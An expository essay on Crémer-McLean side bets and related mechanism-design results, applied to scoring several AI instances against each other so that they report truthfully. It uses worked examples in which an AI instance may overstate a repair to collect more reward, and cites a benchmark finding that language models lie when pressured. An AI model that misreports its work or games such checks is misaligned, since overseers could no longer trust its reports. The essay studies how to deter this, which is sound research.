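# Crémer-McLean side bets and truthful reports from multiple AI instances

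## Private information, payments and beliefs

Mechanism design, a branch of economics, studies which rules lead agents to reveal what only they know and to act well on it. In the 1980s, Jacques Crémer and Richard McLean proved a surprising result about agents whose private information is correlated, so that what one agent knows is a clue to what the others know. The designer of the rules can often get truthful reports from such agents without leaving them any surplus, by adding a side bet, which is an extra transfer to one agent that depends on how its report compares with the others' reports. Economists still disagree about whether this is a usable tool or a sign that the assumptions behind it are too strong. The question became relevant to AI in 2026, when several researchers proposed to discipline AI agents by scoring them against each other. In one of these proposals, *Mechanism Design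 for Alignment and Control*, Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) say they modeled one of their theorems on Crémer and McLean's.

In most of the examples, a company runs three instances of an AI model to overhaul an old program. An instance is one running copy of the model, with its own context and tools. Instance A can open only the first module, B only the second and C only the third. Each reports whether its module needs a light or heavy repair, then does the repair. Heavy repairs earn more reward, so an instance that finds its module needs a light repair may gain by reporting a heavy one.

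Bergemann and colleagues offer two interpretations of an AI system's preferences, and so of what it means for the system to gain something. Literally, its preferences are the rewards that shaped it in training, though training leaves those preferences opaque. Alternatively, "preference" is shorthand for choosing consistently enough that an observer can describe the system as if it maximised some quantity. The theory needs only the second interpretation, plus the assumption that the designer's payments affect that quantity.

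### The designer's problem

An agent's type is everything it knows privately that matters to the designer, such as its information, preferences and beliefs about others. A's type includes the state of the first module and how likely A thinks it is that B has found a mess in the second. Bergemann and colleagues also include capabilities in the type, meaning the actions an agent can carry out and the quality of the evidence it can gather, because developers of AI systems do not know these in advance either. In the examples here, a type is just "light" or "heavy", together with the beliefs that go with it.

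A mechanism is a rule that turns the agents' reports into decisions and payments. The designer announces the rule and commits to it in advance. A transfer is a payment to or from an agent, in money or in reward. A mechanism is incentive-compatible if each agent does best by reporting truthfully when the others do. When the others lie, truthful reporting may not be an agent's best choice.

In his Nobel lecture, *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory*, Myerson (2007) gives a small example of a trading plan that rewards lying. A seller values an object at $0 or $80, and a buyer values it at $20 or $100. Each value is equally likely, and the two people's values are independent. A mediator asks both for their values and proposes a trade whenever the buyer's is higher, at the price halfway between them. A seller with value $0 expects a profit of $30 from honesty, since the price is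 $10 half the time and $50 the other half. If he claims $80, he sells only to the high-value buyer, but at $90, so he expects $45. Myerson fixes the plan by changing the prices and letting some worthwhile trades fall through, one time in twelve overall. Honesty then earns this seller $33.33, the same as lying. The two must still report separately, because a seller who had already heard the buyer report $100 would do better to lie.

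A participation constraint also limits what a designer can do. It requires that each type expect to be no worse off for taking part. *Tutorial on Robust Auction Design* (Brooks and Du, 2021) lets every bidder leave with no gain or loss even after learning its own value, so the mechanism has to satisfy the constraint for each type, not just on average across bidders. An AI instance usually can't opt out this way, and Bergemann and colleagues don't let their agents do so either. The examples still keep the constraint, because a designer who could impose losses at will would have little reason to worry about how much it must pay for truthful reports.

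The other condition is budget balance, which requires transfers to sum to zero across the agents whatever they report. For example, if A gains 3 units of reward, B and C together lose 3. A mechanism in which a company pays for repairs with its own money is not budget-balanced.

A mechanism can take many forms, with any number of rounds and messages, but the revelation principle lets the designer consider only incentive-compatible mechanisms that ask each agent for its type. For any equilibrium of any mechanism, one of these produces the same outcome. It takes each agent's reported type and plays the strategy that an agent of that type used in the original mechanism, including any lies. If an agent could gain by misreporting its type, it could already have gained by changing its strategy in the original mechanism, which would therefore not have been in equilibrium.

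Bergemann and colleagues prove a version of the Crémer-McLean result for AI agents. Because these agents act as well as report, the mechanism must reward them for following instructions as well as for reporting honestly. The version also allows for tests that a capable agent can fail on purpose to pose as a weak one, but that a weak agent cannot pass.

### Truthful reports and true ones

A report is truthful if the agent says what it believes, even if that belief is false. For example, if A opened an out-of-date copy of the module, it may conclude that the repair is light, report that, and be wrong.

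*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) makes the same distinction for language models. It counts a model as lying when its statement contradicts its belief and is meant to convince someone, and as inaccurate when its belief doesn't match the facts. To estimate a model's belief, the researchers asked it neutral questions several times and checked that the answers agreed. They then put the model in a situation that rewarded a false statement, such as writing a press release for a client with something to hide, and compared what it said with that belief. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to have more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) and to be less honest (−0.60). These models, none newer than early 2025, are long out of date, and the second correlation may not hold for their successors, but the results show that accuracy and honesty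 can move in opposite directions.

The distinction assumes that there is a belief to compare the statement with. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) notes that researchers can sometimes identify a model's beliefs from its internals, and that honesty has no operational definition when they cannot.

Theorems about incentives avoid this difficulty by assuming the belief. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) treats each model as having a private answer to a question. An honest model reports that answer, and a deceptive one reports an altered version of it. This definition does not refer to the correct answer, so no payment for truthfulness can guarantee that the reports are correct. If A, B and C misread their modules in the same way, all three can be truthful, and comparing their reports will not expose the mistake.

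### What truth costs when types are independent

This example considers instance A alone. A light repair takes effort that could have earned it 2 units of reward elsewhere, and a heavy repair takes effort that could have earned it 6. The two kinds of repair are equally likely, and either is worth 12 units to the company, which sees the finished work but not the effort that went into it.

If the company could inspect the module itself, it would pay 2 for a light repair and 6 for a heavy one, and keep on average ½(12 − 2) + ½(12 − 6) = 8. It can't, so it has to base the payment on the instance's report. It must pay at least 6 for a heavy report, or an instance with a heavy module would expect to lose by taking part. But then an instance with a light module can report "heavy", collect 6, spend 2 and keep 4. To make the truth as profitable as this lie, the company has to pay 6 for a light report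 too. The instance with a light module then tells the truth and still keeps 4. This surplus is its information rent, the amount a designer must leave an agent because the agent knows something the designer does not. The company's average falls from 8 to 6.

Could the company get away with less? It can make the heavy report less attractive by ordering the repair only with probability q after such a report, still paying 6 when it does. The lie then earns 4q, and so the rent falls to 4q as well. The company's average becomes

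½(12 − 2 − 4q) + ½q(12 − 6) = 5 + q,

which is largest at q = 1, so here it pays the full rent. If the repair were worth only 9, the same sum would come to 3.5 − q/2. The best choice would then be q = 0, and the company would turn down every heavy repair although each is worth 3 more than it costs. It pays for truth either in rent or in useful work left undone.

Sellers face the same choice. *Optimal Auction Design* (Myerson, 1981) gives an example with a single bidder, whose value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100, and a seller to whom the object is worth nothing. The seller does best to set a price of 50 and keep the object if the bidder declines. This earns 25 on average, half of the bidder's average value of 50. Part of the other half goes to bidders with values above 50, who keep the difference between their value and the price. The rest is lost because the object goes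 unsold when the bidder's value is below 50.

A's transfer can also depend on B's report. Suppose unrelated teams wrote the modules, so the state of one gives no information about the state of another. Both types of A then think B is equally likely to report "light" or "heavy". Say the company adds x to A's payment for a heavy report if B also reports "heavy", and y if B reports "light". The expected value of this addition is (x + y)/2, whether A has found a heavy job or is lying about a light one. An addition that costs the truthful agent nothing on average therefore costs the liar nothing either, and the rent stays at 4. Myerson explains that side bets don't help in the independent case because every type of a bidder has the same beliefs about the others.

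### Beliefs from a common prior

But if one team wrote all the modules, a mess in the first makes a mess in the second more likely. The table gives the probability of each combination for A and B, leaving C aside. The numbers come from a two-bidder example by Myerson.

| | B finds light | B finds heavy |
|---|---|---|
| A finds light | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| A finds heavy | 1/6 | 1/3 |

Each row and column adds up to ½, so each module is still equally likely to be light or heavy. But A can now infer something about B's evidence from its own. If A finds a light job, only the top row remains possible. That row has total probability ½, so A's probability that B has also found a light job is (1/3) ÷ (1/2) = 2/3, and its probability that B has found a heavy one is 1/3. If A finds a heavy job, the bottom row gives 1/3 for light and 2/3 for heavy. B's beliefs come from the columns in the same way. If the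 modules were independent, every cell would be ¼, and A would give probability ½ to B finding a light job whichever job A found.

A table used in this way is a common prior, a single probability distribution that every agent conditions on its own private information to form its beliefs. Calling the prior "common" assumes that A and B agree on all four numbers before they see any evidence, so any later disagreement comes from the different evidence they have seen.

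Qiu and colleagues assume that all the models share a prior distribution over their personal answers, though they call this assumption unrealistic because developers may train models on different data. Bergemann and colleagues do not require a common prior, but their designer has to know what each type believes. How much the results depend on a common prior is disputed.

### Paying for a stated probability

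The company could also ask A how likely B is to report "heavy", and pay A according to what B reports. Some payment rules reward exaggeration. Suppose A states a probability p, and receives p if B reports "heavy" and 1 − p if B reports "light". If A thinks the probability of "heavy" is 2/3, its expected payment is (2/3)p + (1/3)(1 − p) = 1/3 + p/3. This increases with p, so A does best by stating p = 1.

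A proper scoring rule is a payment for a stated probability that is largest in expectation when the statement matches the agent's belief. The best-known example, which Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, trace to a paper of 1950 by Brier, is the quadratic rule. Up to a constant that does not affect incentives, it pays

- 2p − p² − (1 − p)² if B reports "heavy",
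- 2(1 − p) − p² − (1 − p)² if B reports "light".

Write q for the probability that A really holds. Weighting the two payments by q and 1 − q gives the expected payment, and collecting terms turns it into

q² + (1 − q)² − 2(p − q)².

A's statement p appears only in the last term, which is zero when p = q and negative otherwise. A therefore does best by stating its true belief, and the loss from stating anything else grows with the square of the distance between p and q. If q = 2/3, A earns 5/9 on average by stating the truth and 1/3 by stating either p = 1 or p = 1/3. Truthful statements are also best with more than two possible outcomes, and the expected loss is then the sum of the squared differences between the stated and believed probabilities.

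All this assumes that A is risk-neutral and maximises its expected payment, and that B reports truthfully. The designer can choose the size of the payments, because multiplying the rule by a positive number doesn't change which statement is best for A, but multiplies the loss from every other statement. A light type that stated the heavy type's beliefs would lose 2/9. Multiplying the rule by 18 raises that loss to 4, which equals the light type's gain from calling its repair heavy. Crémer and McLean's construction uses a loss of this kind to offset that gain.

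## The case for side bets

### A bet on another agent's report

In the repair example, the company paid 6 for every report, and an instance with a light module kept 4. If one team wrote all the modules, so that B's finding matches A's with probability 2/3, a side bet can take back that 4. The company could add 4 to A's payment for a heavy report when B also reports "heavy", and subtract 8 when B reports "light". If A has a heavy module, it expects B to report "heavy" with probability 2/3, and the bet is worth (2/3)4 − (1/3)8 = 0. If A has a light module and lies, that probability is only 1/3, and the bet is worth (1/3)4 − (2/3)8 = −4, which cancels the 4 the lie would have earned.

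The company can now pay 2 for a light report and an average of 6 for a heavy one. It keeps 8 on average, as much as if it could inspect the module itself. At these stakes an instance with a light module does equally well by lying or telling the truth, and slightly higher stakes make the truth strictly better. The bet also makes heavy jobs worth ordering when a repair is worth only 9. Without the bet, the company did best to turn down every heavy job and kept 3.5 on average. Now it can order them all and keep ½(9 − 2) + ½(9 − 6) = 5.

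The necessary stakes depend on how closely the agents' information is related. Take two agents who each see a signal, high or low. Whichever signal one agent sees, the other agent's signal matches it with probability q, which is more than ½. An agent receives x if the two reports match and pays qx/(1 − q) if they differ. When the other agent is truthful, a truthful agent expects

qx − (1 − q) · qx/(1 − q) = 0.

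A liar's report matches with probability only 1 − q, so the liar expects

(1 − q)x − q · qx/(1 − q) = −x(2q − 1)/(1 − q).

If the lie would otherwise gain g, the bet deters it once x reaches g(1 − q)/(2q − 1).

| Probability of a match, q | Prize for a match | Penalty for a mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.125g | 1.125g |
| 2/3 | g | 2g |
| 0.6 | 2g | 3g |
| 0.51 | 24.5g | 25.5g |

The penalty exceeds the prize by g, and truthful agents also pay it whenever their signals differ. This happens one time in ten at q = 0.9 and almost half the time at q = 0.51. At q = 0.51, a truthful agent is therefore betting about 25 times the value of the lie on nearly a coin toss. No stake works at q = ½, where the signals are independent, but any correlation is enough if the agents are risk-neutral and can bear the losses. A cap on losses would rule out the weaker correlations.

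### The theorem

An agent may have many types, and there may be many others to bet on. In *Full Extraction of the Surplus in Bayesian and Dominant Strategy Auctions*, Crémer and McLean (1988) identified exactly when a seller auctioning a single object can earn as much, on average, as if it knew every bidder's willingness to pay. This depends on whether the seller can construct lotteries with the right properties, and these lotteries are the side bets.

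If the auction only has to be incentive-compatible, the condition is convex independence. The beliefs of type t, written π(t), are a list of the probabilities that t gives to each combination of reports by the other agents. Convex independence holds if no type's list is a weighted average of the lists of that agent's other types, with nonnegative weights that add up to 1. In the repair example, A has two types, with beliefs (2/3, 1/3) and (1/3, 2/3). Each type has only one other type to average over, so the condition holds if the two lists differ, as they do here.

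*Detectability, Duality, and Surplus Extraction* (Lopomo, Rigotti and Shannon, 2019) gives the standard proof for finitely many types. The proof starts from an ordinary incentive-compatible mechanism, such as paying 6 for every report, in which type t keeps a surplus v(t). The designer then adds a fee that depends on the agent's own report and the other agents' reports.

The first step is to find the right bet for each type. Lists of probabilities are points in space, and the weighted averages of the other types' beliefs fill out a solid shape with flat sides. Convex independence puts π(t) outside this shape. A basic theorem of geometry says that a flat surface, or hyperplane, can then separate the point from the shape. The coefficients that define the surface serve as a bet z, with one amount due for each combination of the others' reports. Type s expects to pay the sum of these amounts,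 each multiplied by the probability that s gives to it, which is written π(s)·z. Separation means that type t expects to pay less than any other type does. Adding the same constant to every amount shifts all the expected payments equally, so the designer can choose the constant that makes type t's expected payment zero. Then

π(t)·z = 0, and π(s)·z > 0 for every other type s.

So type t regards the bet as fair, and every other type regards it as a loss.

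The second step is to scale it up. An agent that reports t pays the fee v(t) + αz, where α is a positive number. A truthful type t expects to pay v(t), which is its whole surplus, and is left with zero. If type s claims to be t, it gets at most v(s) from the ordinary mechanism, since lying didn't pay there, and it expects to pay v(t) + α π(s)·z. It therefore ends up with at most

v(s) − v(t) − α π(s)·z,

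which is negative once α is larger than (v(s) − v(t)) / (π(s)·z). With finitely many types there are finitely many such ratios, so some α exceeds them all. The designer does the same for each type of each agent. Nobody gains by lying, and nobody keeps a rent.

In the repair example, a light type keeps 4 under the ordinary mechanism and a heavy type keeps nothing. The bet attached to a heavy report pays 1 if B reports "heavy" and loses 2 if B reports "light". A light type expects to lose 1 on this bet, so α has to be 4, which again gives stakes of 4 and 8.

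Lopomo and colleagues note that convex independence holds for almost every assignment of beliefs to types if there are at least as many possible outcomes to bet on as there are types. Extra agents help by adding outcomes, since A can bet on only two reports from B alone but on four combinations of reports from B and C. "Almost every" means that the exceptions take up zero volume in the space of all possible beliefs, but they may still be the cases that matter in practice.

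### Truth is easier to get than the whole surplus

One such exception arises when an agent can be more or less well informed. Suppose A sometimes has to report before reading its module. It then assigns probability ½ to each of B's possible reports, which is halfway between the beliefs of its light and heavy types, so convex independence fails. Reading the module takes 1 unit of effort and the repair takes 2 or 6, so an instance that hasn't read the module expects a total of 5.

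The company must pay this unread type at least 5 on average. Whatever bet it attaches to the report "not read yet", the unread type's expected payment is the average of what the light and heavy types would expect from making the same report. Those two types would therefore also expect at least 5 on average if they made it. Their repairs cost them 2 and 6, or 4 on average, so their gains from pretending not to have read the module add up to at least 2. The company has to leave them that much for telling the truth. Changing the stakes can't prevent this, because any bet that is fair to the unread type favours one of the other two as much as it hurts the other.

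The company can still get truthful reports. The three types hold different beliefs about the other agents, so A satisfies the weaker separation condition, which requires only that. Bergemann and colleagues show that a quadratic score on the others' reports is enough under this condition. Let M be the most that any lie could gain before scoring, and let δ be the smallest squared distance between the beliefs of two types of one agent. If the designer multiplies the score by Λ, a lie lowers the expected score by at least Λδ and gains at most M, so telling the truth is the best choice whenever Λ is at least M/δ.

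For A, the closest beliefs are those of the unread type and either of the others, at a squared distance of (1/6)² + (1/6)² = 1/18. The most A can gain from any lie is 4, when a light type claims to be heavy, so Λ = 72 is enough. Λ = 54 is also enough, because the light and heavy types' beliefs are farther apart than that, and A can gain at most 3 by lying between types with the closest beliefs.

But the score leaves money with the agent. At Λ = 54, a truthful light or heavy type expects a score of 54 × 5/9 = 30, and the unread type expects 54 × ½ = 27. The company can charge everyone 27 to take part, but if it charges everyone more, the unread type loses by taking part. It can charge an extra 3 for a heavy report, because a heavy type still wouldn't claim to be unread, since the 5 paid for an unread report doesn't cover its repair, which costs 6. But a light type charged an extra 3 would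 claim to be unread, since its repair costs only 2. So the light type keeps 3, although the light and heavy types need to keep only 2 between them. A bet designed for the purpose would let the company leave them 1 each. It would pay 11 for the unread report when B reports "heavy" and take 1 when B reports "light".

In general, a truthful agent's expected quadratic score depends only on its beliefs and is unrelated to the surplus the designer wants to recover. *Elicitability* (Azrieli, Chambers and colleagues, 2023) gives this as the reason that Crémer and McLean didn't use such a score. With a separate bet for each type, the designer can set each type's expected fee freely. The paper also explains that the designer lacks this freedom when an expert's uncertainty can vary, because an uncertain expert's beliefs are a mixture of those of better-informed experts, just as the unread type's are.

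The difference matters less to a designer who doesn't mind paying. Bergemann and colleagues need only the separation condition because they treat reward to an AI agent as free. But a company that pays for repairs out of its own budget wants to limit rents as well as get honest reports.

### Bets that don't depend on the agent's own report

The fees so far make truth the best choice for an agent that expects the others to be truthful. The earlier paper *Optimal Selling Strategies under Uncertainty for a Discriminating Monopolist* (Crémer and McLean, 1985) gives sufficient conditions for a seller to extract the full surplus in an ex post equilibrium, even when one buyer's value for the goods depends on what other buyers know. In this stronger kind of equilibrium, an agent would still report truthfully after learning everyone else's type, provided the others report truthfully too. If each agent's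 value depends only on its own information, truth is a dominant strategy, meaning it is best whatever the others report.

A short proof in the lecture notes *Auctions 4* starts with an auction in which truthful reporting is already best in this stronger sense. Each bidder then pays an entry fee that depends only on the other bidders' reports. A bidder can't change its own fee, so the fee gives it no reason to lie.

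For example, suppose two bidders each value an object at 40 or 100, with both values equally likely, and their values match with probability 2/3. In a second-price auction, the higher bidder wins and pays the other's bid. A bidder's own bid affects whether it wins but not the price it pays, so it may as well bid its true value. A low bidder gains nothing. A high bidder gains 60 if the other is low, which happens with probability 1/3, so its expected gain is 20. The seller's average revenue is 60.

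Now the seller adds an entry fee. Each bidder pays 40 if the other bids 100 and receives 20 if the other bids 40. A low bidder expects to pay (1/3)40 − (2/3)20 = 0. A high bidder expects to pay (2/3)40 − (1/3)20 = 20, which is its entire gain from the auction. Bidders still have the same reasons to bid truthfully, and the seller's average revenue rises to 80, the object's full average value to whichever bidder values it more.

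To find these fees, the seller solves one linear equation for each type, which sets the type's expected fee equal to its expected gain. A solution exists for every possible pattern of gains only if the types' beliefs are linearly independent (the belief matrix has full rank), meaning that no type's beliefs are a weighted sum of the others', even with negative weights. This is stronger than convex independence, which rules out only weighted averages. When values depend on other bidders' information, the notes also assume that each bidder's information affects its own value more than anyone else's.

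*Information Revelation in Constant-Sum Games* (2024) has an example where convex independence holds but linear independence doesn't. Each of two players has four equally likely signals, and a player's beliefs about the other's signal are as follows.

| Own signal | Other has 1 | Other has 2 | Other has 3 | Other has 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
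| 3 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

Each type gives its own signal a probability of 0.4, and every other type gives that signal a lower probability, so no row is an average of the others. But rows 1 and 3 have the same sum as rows 2 and 4. If a fee depends only on the other player's report, the expected fees of types 1 and 3 must add up to the same total as those of types 2 and 4. If the bidders' gains don't fit this pattern, the seller can't recover them all with such a fee. The seller can recover them all with fees that also depend on the bidder's own report, but then truthful reporting is best only for a bidder who expects the others to be truthful.

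The stronger version makes an agent's honesty depend less on what it thinks of the others. In the auction, a bidder who suspects the other of lying still has no reason to lie. But the seller needs to know the bidders' beliefs to set the fee, and whether a bidder is willing to take part still depends on those beliefs. A high bidder who is sure the other will also bid 100 expects to gain nothing in the auction and to pay a fee of 40 to enter.

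### Infinitely many types

An instance's confidence that its module needs a heavy repair could be any number between 0 and 1, so there could be infinitely many types. The last step of the proof can then fail. As type s gets closer to type t, the gain from imitating t and the expected loss on the bet both shrink, but the ratio of gain to loss can grow without limit. There may then be no single α that deters every type.

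McAfee and Reny (1992), in *Correlated Information and Mechanism Design*, found the condition under which a designer can still recover all but an arbitrarily small part of the surplus. It extends convex independence by ruling out any type whose beliefs are an average of other types' beliefs, even an average over infinitely many types. The condition is necessary and sufficient for recovering every pattern of rents that varies continuously with type.

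Their mechanism has two separate parts. The agent first picks from a short menu of fee schedules, each of which sets the agent's fee for every possible report by the other agent. It then plays an ordinary mechanism, such as a second-price auction. The designer doesn't use the choice of schedule in the auction, so the agent picks the schedule with the lowest expected fee. The designer recovers the rents through the menu and relies on the auction's own rules to keep the agent honest.

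Positive correlation between agents' types isn't enough for side bets to extract all the rent. In an example by McAfee and Reny, types run from 0 to 1, and higher types consistently expect the other agent's type to be higher. But type ½'s beliefs are exactly halfway between those of types 0 and 1, so the expected cost of any schedule to type ½ is the average of its expected costs to types 0 and 1. Suppose type t has a rent of t², so types 0, ½ and 1 have rents of 0, ¼ and 1. For type ½ to take part, some schedule must have an expected cost to it of at most ¼. The same schedule costs types 0 and 1 at most ½ in total, so they keep at least ½ of their combined rent of 1.

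Where the condition does hold, the effects go beyond auctions. In the earlier example by Myerson, a mediator had to let some worthwhile trades between a buyer and a seller fall through because their values were independent. When the values are correlated, McAfee and Reny have the buyer pay the seller's reported cost and the seller receive the buyer's reported value. Neither can improve their own price by lying, and every worthwhile trade goes ahead. The mediator has to make up the difference, which equals the whole gain from trade. But the buyer and the seller each expect to receive that gain, so the mediator can recover nearly all of it from each of them through fees and come out ahead by almost the full gain. McAfee and Reny conclude that the rents and inefficiencies usually blamed on private information are an artifact of assuming that the information is independent.

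Lopomo and colleagues show that sometimes no menu, even an infinitely long one, can recover the last small part of the surplus. In their counterexample, the types' beliefs form a smooth curve with types 0 and 1 at its ends. The curve meets the straight line between its ends so smoothly that any bet that is fair to type 0 and favours no type must also be fair to type 1. If type 1 has the larger rent, it can choose type 0's schedule and keep the difference. The designer can get arbitrarily close to full extraction by tilting the bet slightly against type 1, but this leaves a small rent to some types near type 0. The problem never arises with finitely many types, because convex independence then guarantees every type a bet that is fair to it alone.

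Lopomo and colleagues also give a new proof of McAfee and Reny's theorem by duality, a method that pairs a minimisation problem with a related maximisation problem. The designer looks for the bets that come closest to meeting all the requirements. If even the best bets fell short by some fixed amount, the solution to the paired problem would show that some type's beliefs are a weighted average of other types' beliefs, which the theorem's condition forbids. The proof shows that suitable bets exist without constructing them. Lopomo and colleagues find the method attractive because it might carry over to agents who are not risk-neutral.

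### Many experts and a small bet

The stake in the matching example is proportional to g, the gain from lying. If g is small, a modest bet can be enough to deter lying even when the correlation is weak. In *Aggregation of Expert Opinions*, Gerardi, McLean and Postlewaite (2008) study a setting in which g shrinks as the number of agents grows. Their agents all advise on one decision, and the designer has no money to pay them.

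In the main example, a commander wants to attack if the enemy is weak. Field officers have some information about the enemy's strength, but may prefer not to fight even if the enemy is weak. The commander asks each officer whether the enemy is strong or weak, and which action the officer would like. Usually the commander follows the majority's assessment of the enemy. With a small probability, the commander instead picks one officer at random. If that officer's assessment matched the majority's, the commander takes the action the officer asked for. Otherwise, the commander chooses an action at random.

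This is a side bet in which the reward is influence. If the others are truthful and have good information, an officer is more likely to agree with the majority when he reports what he has seen. He can gain from a lie only if it changes the majority.

A rough calculation shows how much having more officers helps. Suppose each officer is right 70% of the time, a strong and a weak enemy are equally likely beforehand, and an officer who has seen a weak enemy still wants no attack. His lie changes the outcome only if the other officers are evenly split. With 51 officers, this happens about once in 700 times, and the commander has to use the check about a quarter of the time to make honesty worthwhile. With 101 officers, it happens about once in 77,000 times, and the commander has to use the check less than 1% of the time.

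As the group grows, each officer's chance of being picked falls, but Gerardi and colleagues prove that each officer's influence on the decision falls faster. With enough officers, the commander can therefore come as close as he likes to his preferred decision rule. The same is true with a fixed number of officers, at least three, if their information is accurate enough.

The commander needs to know much less than Crémer and McLean's seller does. He doesn't need to know the officers' preferences, because the scheme gives them a reason to state these honestly. He needs only a lower bound on the accuracy of their information, and if in doubt he can use the check more often. When the officers' information is accurate, groups smaller than a majority gain little by coordinating their lies.

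The scheme has limits. It can also be an equilibrium for all the officers to report a strong enemy, and they might prefer that equilibrium to the truthful one. The commander must be able to commit to an action he dislikes if a checked officer asks for it. If gathering information takes effort, an officer whose report hardly matters has little reason to make that effort. Larger numbers also help only when there is a single shared decision. In the repair example, A's gain from lying is the pay for its own module, so it stays at 4 however many instances the company runs.

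### Crémer and McLean's own doubts

Without such a shared decision, a weak correlation requires very large bets. *Quasi-Robust Multiagent Contracts* (Arya, Demski and colleagues, 2009) gives a version of Crémer and McLean's auction for two bidders whose values match with probability p. The payments contain a term with 2p − 1 in the denominator, so they grow without limit as p approaches ½. With possible values of 40 and 100 and p = 0.51, a high bidder who meets another high bidder pays about 425 for an even chance at the object. A high bidder who meets a low one receives the object plus about 290, so high bidders break even on average.

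Crémer and McLean did not believe that real auctions work like this. In a passage from their 1988 paper, quoted by Arya and colleagues, they observe that their theorem lets the seller take the full surplus in nearly all auctions, so buyers' private information should make no practical difference. They write that economic intuition and informal evidence "suggest this result is counterfactual", although they knew of no way to test it. They suggested that the necessary information is costly to gather, and that sellers may settle for far simpler auctions that earn less.

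## Side bets that sum to zero

The designer has been on the other side of every bet so far. In the repair example, the company paid A when A's "heavy" report matched B's and collected from A when it didn't. Sometimes there is no outsider to take the other side. Kosenok and Severinov (2008), in *Individually rational, budget-balanced mechanisms and allocation of surplus*, mention laws and constitutions, whose drafters may no longer be around when people use them. The agents then have to fund each other's bets, so that their transfers sum to zero whatever they report. Three or more agents can nearly always do this, but two often can't.

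### Independent types

Side bets don't work when types are independent, but the designer can still get truthful reports with a balanced budget. D'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet's *Incentives and Incomplete Information* describes a way to do this, now called the expected-externality mechanism. Each agent receives a payment equal to the average benefit its report brings to the others. This payment plus the agent's own benefit equals the group's total, so the agent does best by reporting its true type, which leads to the best decision for the group. The other agents split the payment equally. An agent's share depends only on the others' reports, so it can't lower its share by lying.

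In Myerson's example, the seller values an object at $0 or $80, and the buyer values it at $20 or $100. If the seller reports $0, they always trade. The buyer then gets something worth $60 on average, so the seller receives $60. If the seller reports $80, they trade only when the buyer's value is $100. This is worth $50 to the buyer on average, so the seller receives $50. A buyer who reports $100 always gets the object, which costs the seller $40 on average, so the buyer pays an extra $40. A buyer who reports $20 gets the object only from a seller who values it at $0, and pays nothing extra. The buyer's total payments to the seller are as follows.

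| | Buyer reports 20 | Buyer reports 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Seller reports 0 | 60 | 100 |
| Seller reports 80 | 50 (no trade) | 90 |

Everyone does best by reporting truthfully. For example, a seller with value $0 expects $80 if he is honest and $70 if he claims a value of $80. But a buyer with value $20 pays $55 on average for a 50% chance of getting the object, so he expects to lose $45. A fixed payment from the seller can't cover this loss, because a seller with value $80 expects to gain only $30.

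No other balanced mechanism can satisfy the participation constraint here if every worthwhile trade goes ahead. A seller with value $0 who claims $80 still trades half the time, and his cost is $80 lower than that of the type he imitates, so he must expect at least $40 from reporting honestly. The same is true of a buyer with value $100, who could claim $20. Each of these types occurs half the time, so the two rents add up to $40 on average, but the trades are worth only $35. Dropping one in six of the trades worth $20, as Myerson does, lowers both the rents and the gains from trade to $33.33.

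Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, prove that the conflict is general. If the two values are independent and can each lie anywhere in overlapping intervals, no incentive-compatible mechanism can satisfy the participation constraint and complete every worthwhile trade without outside money. When both values are equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, an outsider has to contribute at least 1/6 on average, which is as much as the trades are worth. Without a subsidy, the best mechanism completes a trade only if the buyer's value is at least ¼ higher than the seller's, and it captures 27/32 of the possible gains. The theorem can fail when there are only a few possible values. For example, if the seller's value is 1 or 4 and the buyer's is 0 or 3, a fixed price of 2 is enough.

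### Two agents betting against each other

Correlation makes side bets possible again. McAfee and Reny's mediator used them to complete every trade, but first had to supply money equal to the whole gain from trade. Could two agents complete every trade without anyone supplying that money?

Suppose A and B both make the bet from the repair example, each taking the other side of the other's bet. An instance that reports "heavy" wins 4 if the other does too and loses 8 if it doesn't. When both report "heavy", the two payments of 4 cancel. When only one does, it pays the other 8. If A has a heavy module and says so, it breaks even on the repair and pays B 8 one time in three, so it expects to lose 8/3. If it reports "light", it loses 4 on the repair but collects 8 from B two times in three, so it expects to gain 4/3. Kosenok and Severinov call this an incentive to "rig the lottery", because A's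 lie makes B's honest report look false.

Changing the stakes doesn't help if both agents are tempted to lie in both directions. Take again the two agents whose high or low signals (H or L) match with probability q > ½, and suppose that each gains g by misreporting either signal. Let T(a, b) be what agent 2 pays agent 1 when they report a and b. Agent 1 is honest about a high signal if

q[T(H,H) − T(L,H)] + (1 − q)[T(H,L) − T(L,L)] ≥ g,

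and honest about a low signal if

q[T(L,L) − T(H,L)] + (1 − q)[T(L,H) − T(H,H)] ≥ g.

Adding the two conditions gives

(2q − 1)[T(H,H) + T(L,L) − T(H,L) − T(L,H)] ≥ 2g.

So the expression in square brackets must be positive, which means agent 1 has to profit from matching reports. Agent 2 receives −T, so the same calculation for agent 2 requires that expression to be negative. Therefore, no zero-sum bet can deter both agents.

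The obstacle is smaller when some lies would leave an agent worse off even without transfers. Adding up the conditions for both agents shows that zero-sum transfers can deter all four lies only if the gains from those lies sum to zero or less. *Bayesian incentive compatible beliefs* (d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet, 1982) shows that, for signals of this kind, this always holds if the designer wants the decision worth most to the two agents in total and each agent's value depends only on its own type.

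In the repair example, the gains from lying sum to zero, since a light type gains 4 by claiming to be heavy and a heavy type loses 4 by claiming to be light. If A and B agree that whoever reports "heavy" pays the other 4, neither gains by lying. But a heavy type gets its 4 back only two times in three, so it expects to lose 4/3, while a light type expects to gain 4/3. If the company pays only what the repairs cost, no zero-sum transfers can do better. A bet that is fair to a heavy type and deters a light type from lying has to pay at least 4 when both report "heavy", and A and B can't each collect 4 from the other.

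With more types, even truthful reports may be impossible to obtain. *Incentives and the Existence of Pareto-Optimal Revelation Mechanisms* (d'Aspremont, Crémer and Gérard-Varet, 1990) gives an example in which two people, each with six possible types, decide whether to go ahead with a project. Adding up a chain of the conditions for honesty cancels all the transfers and leaves the false inequality 0 ≥ 1. The problem persists if the beliefs change slightly.

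### A third agent to pay for the bet

A third agent removes the conflict, because it can pay for a bet whose outcome it doesn't influence.
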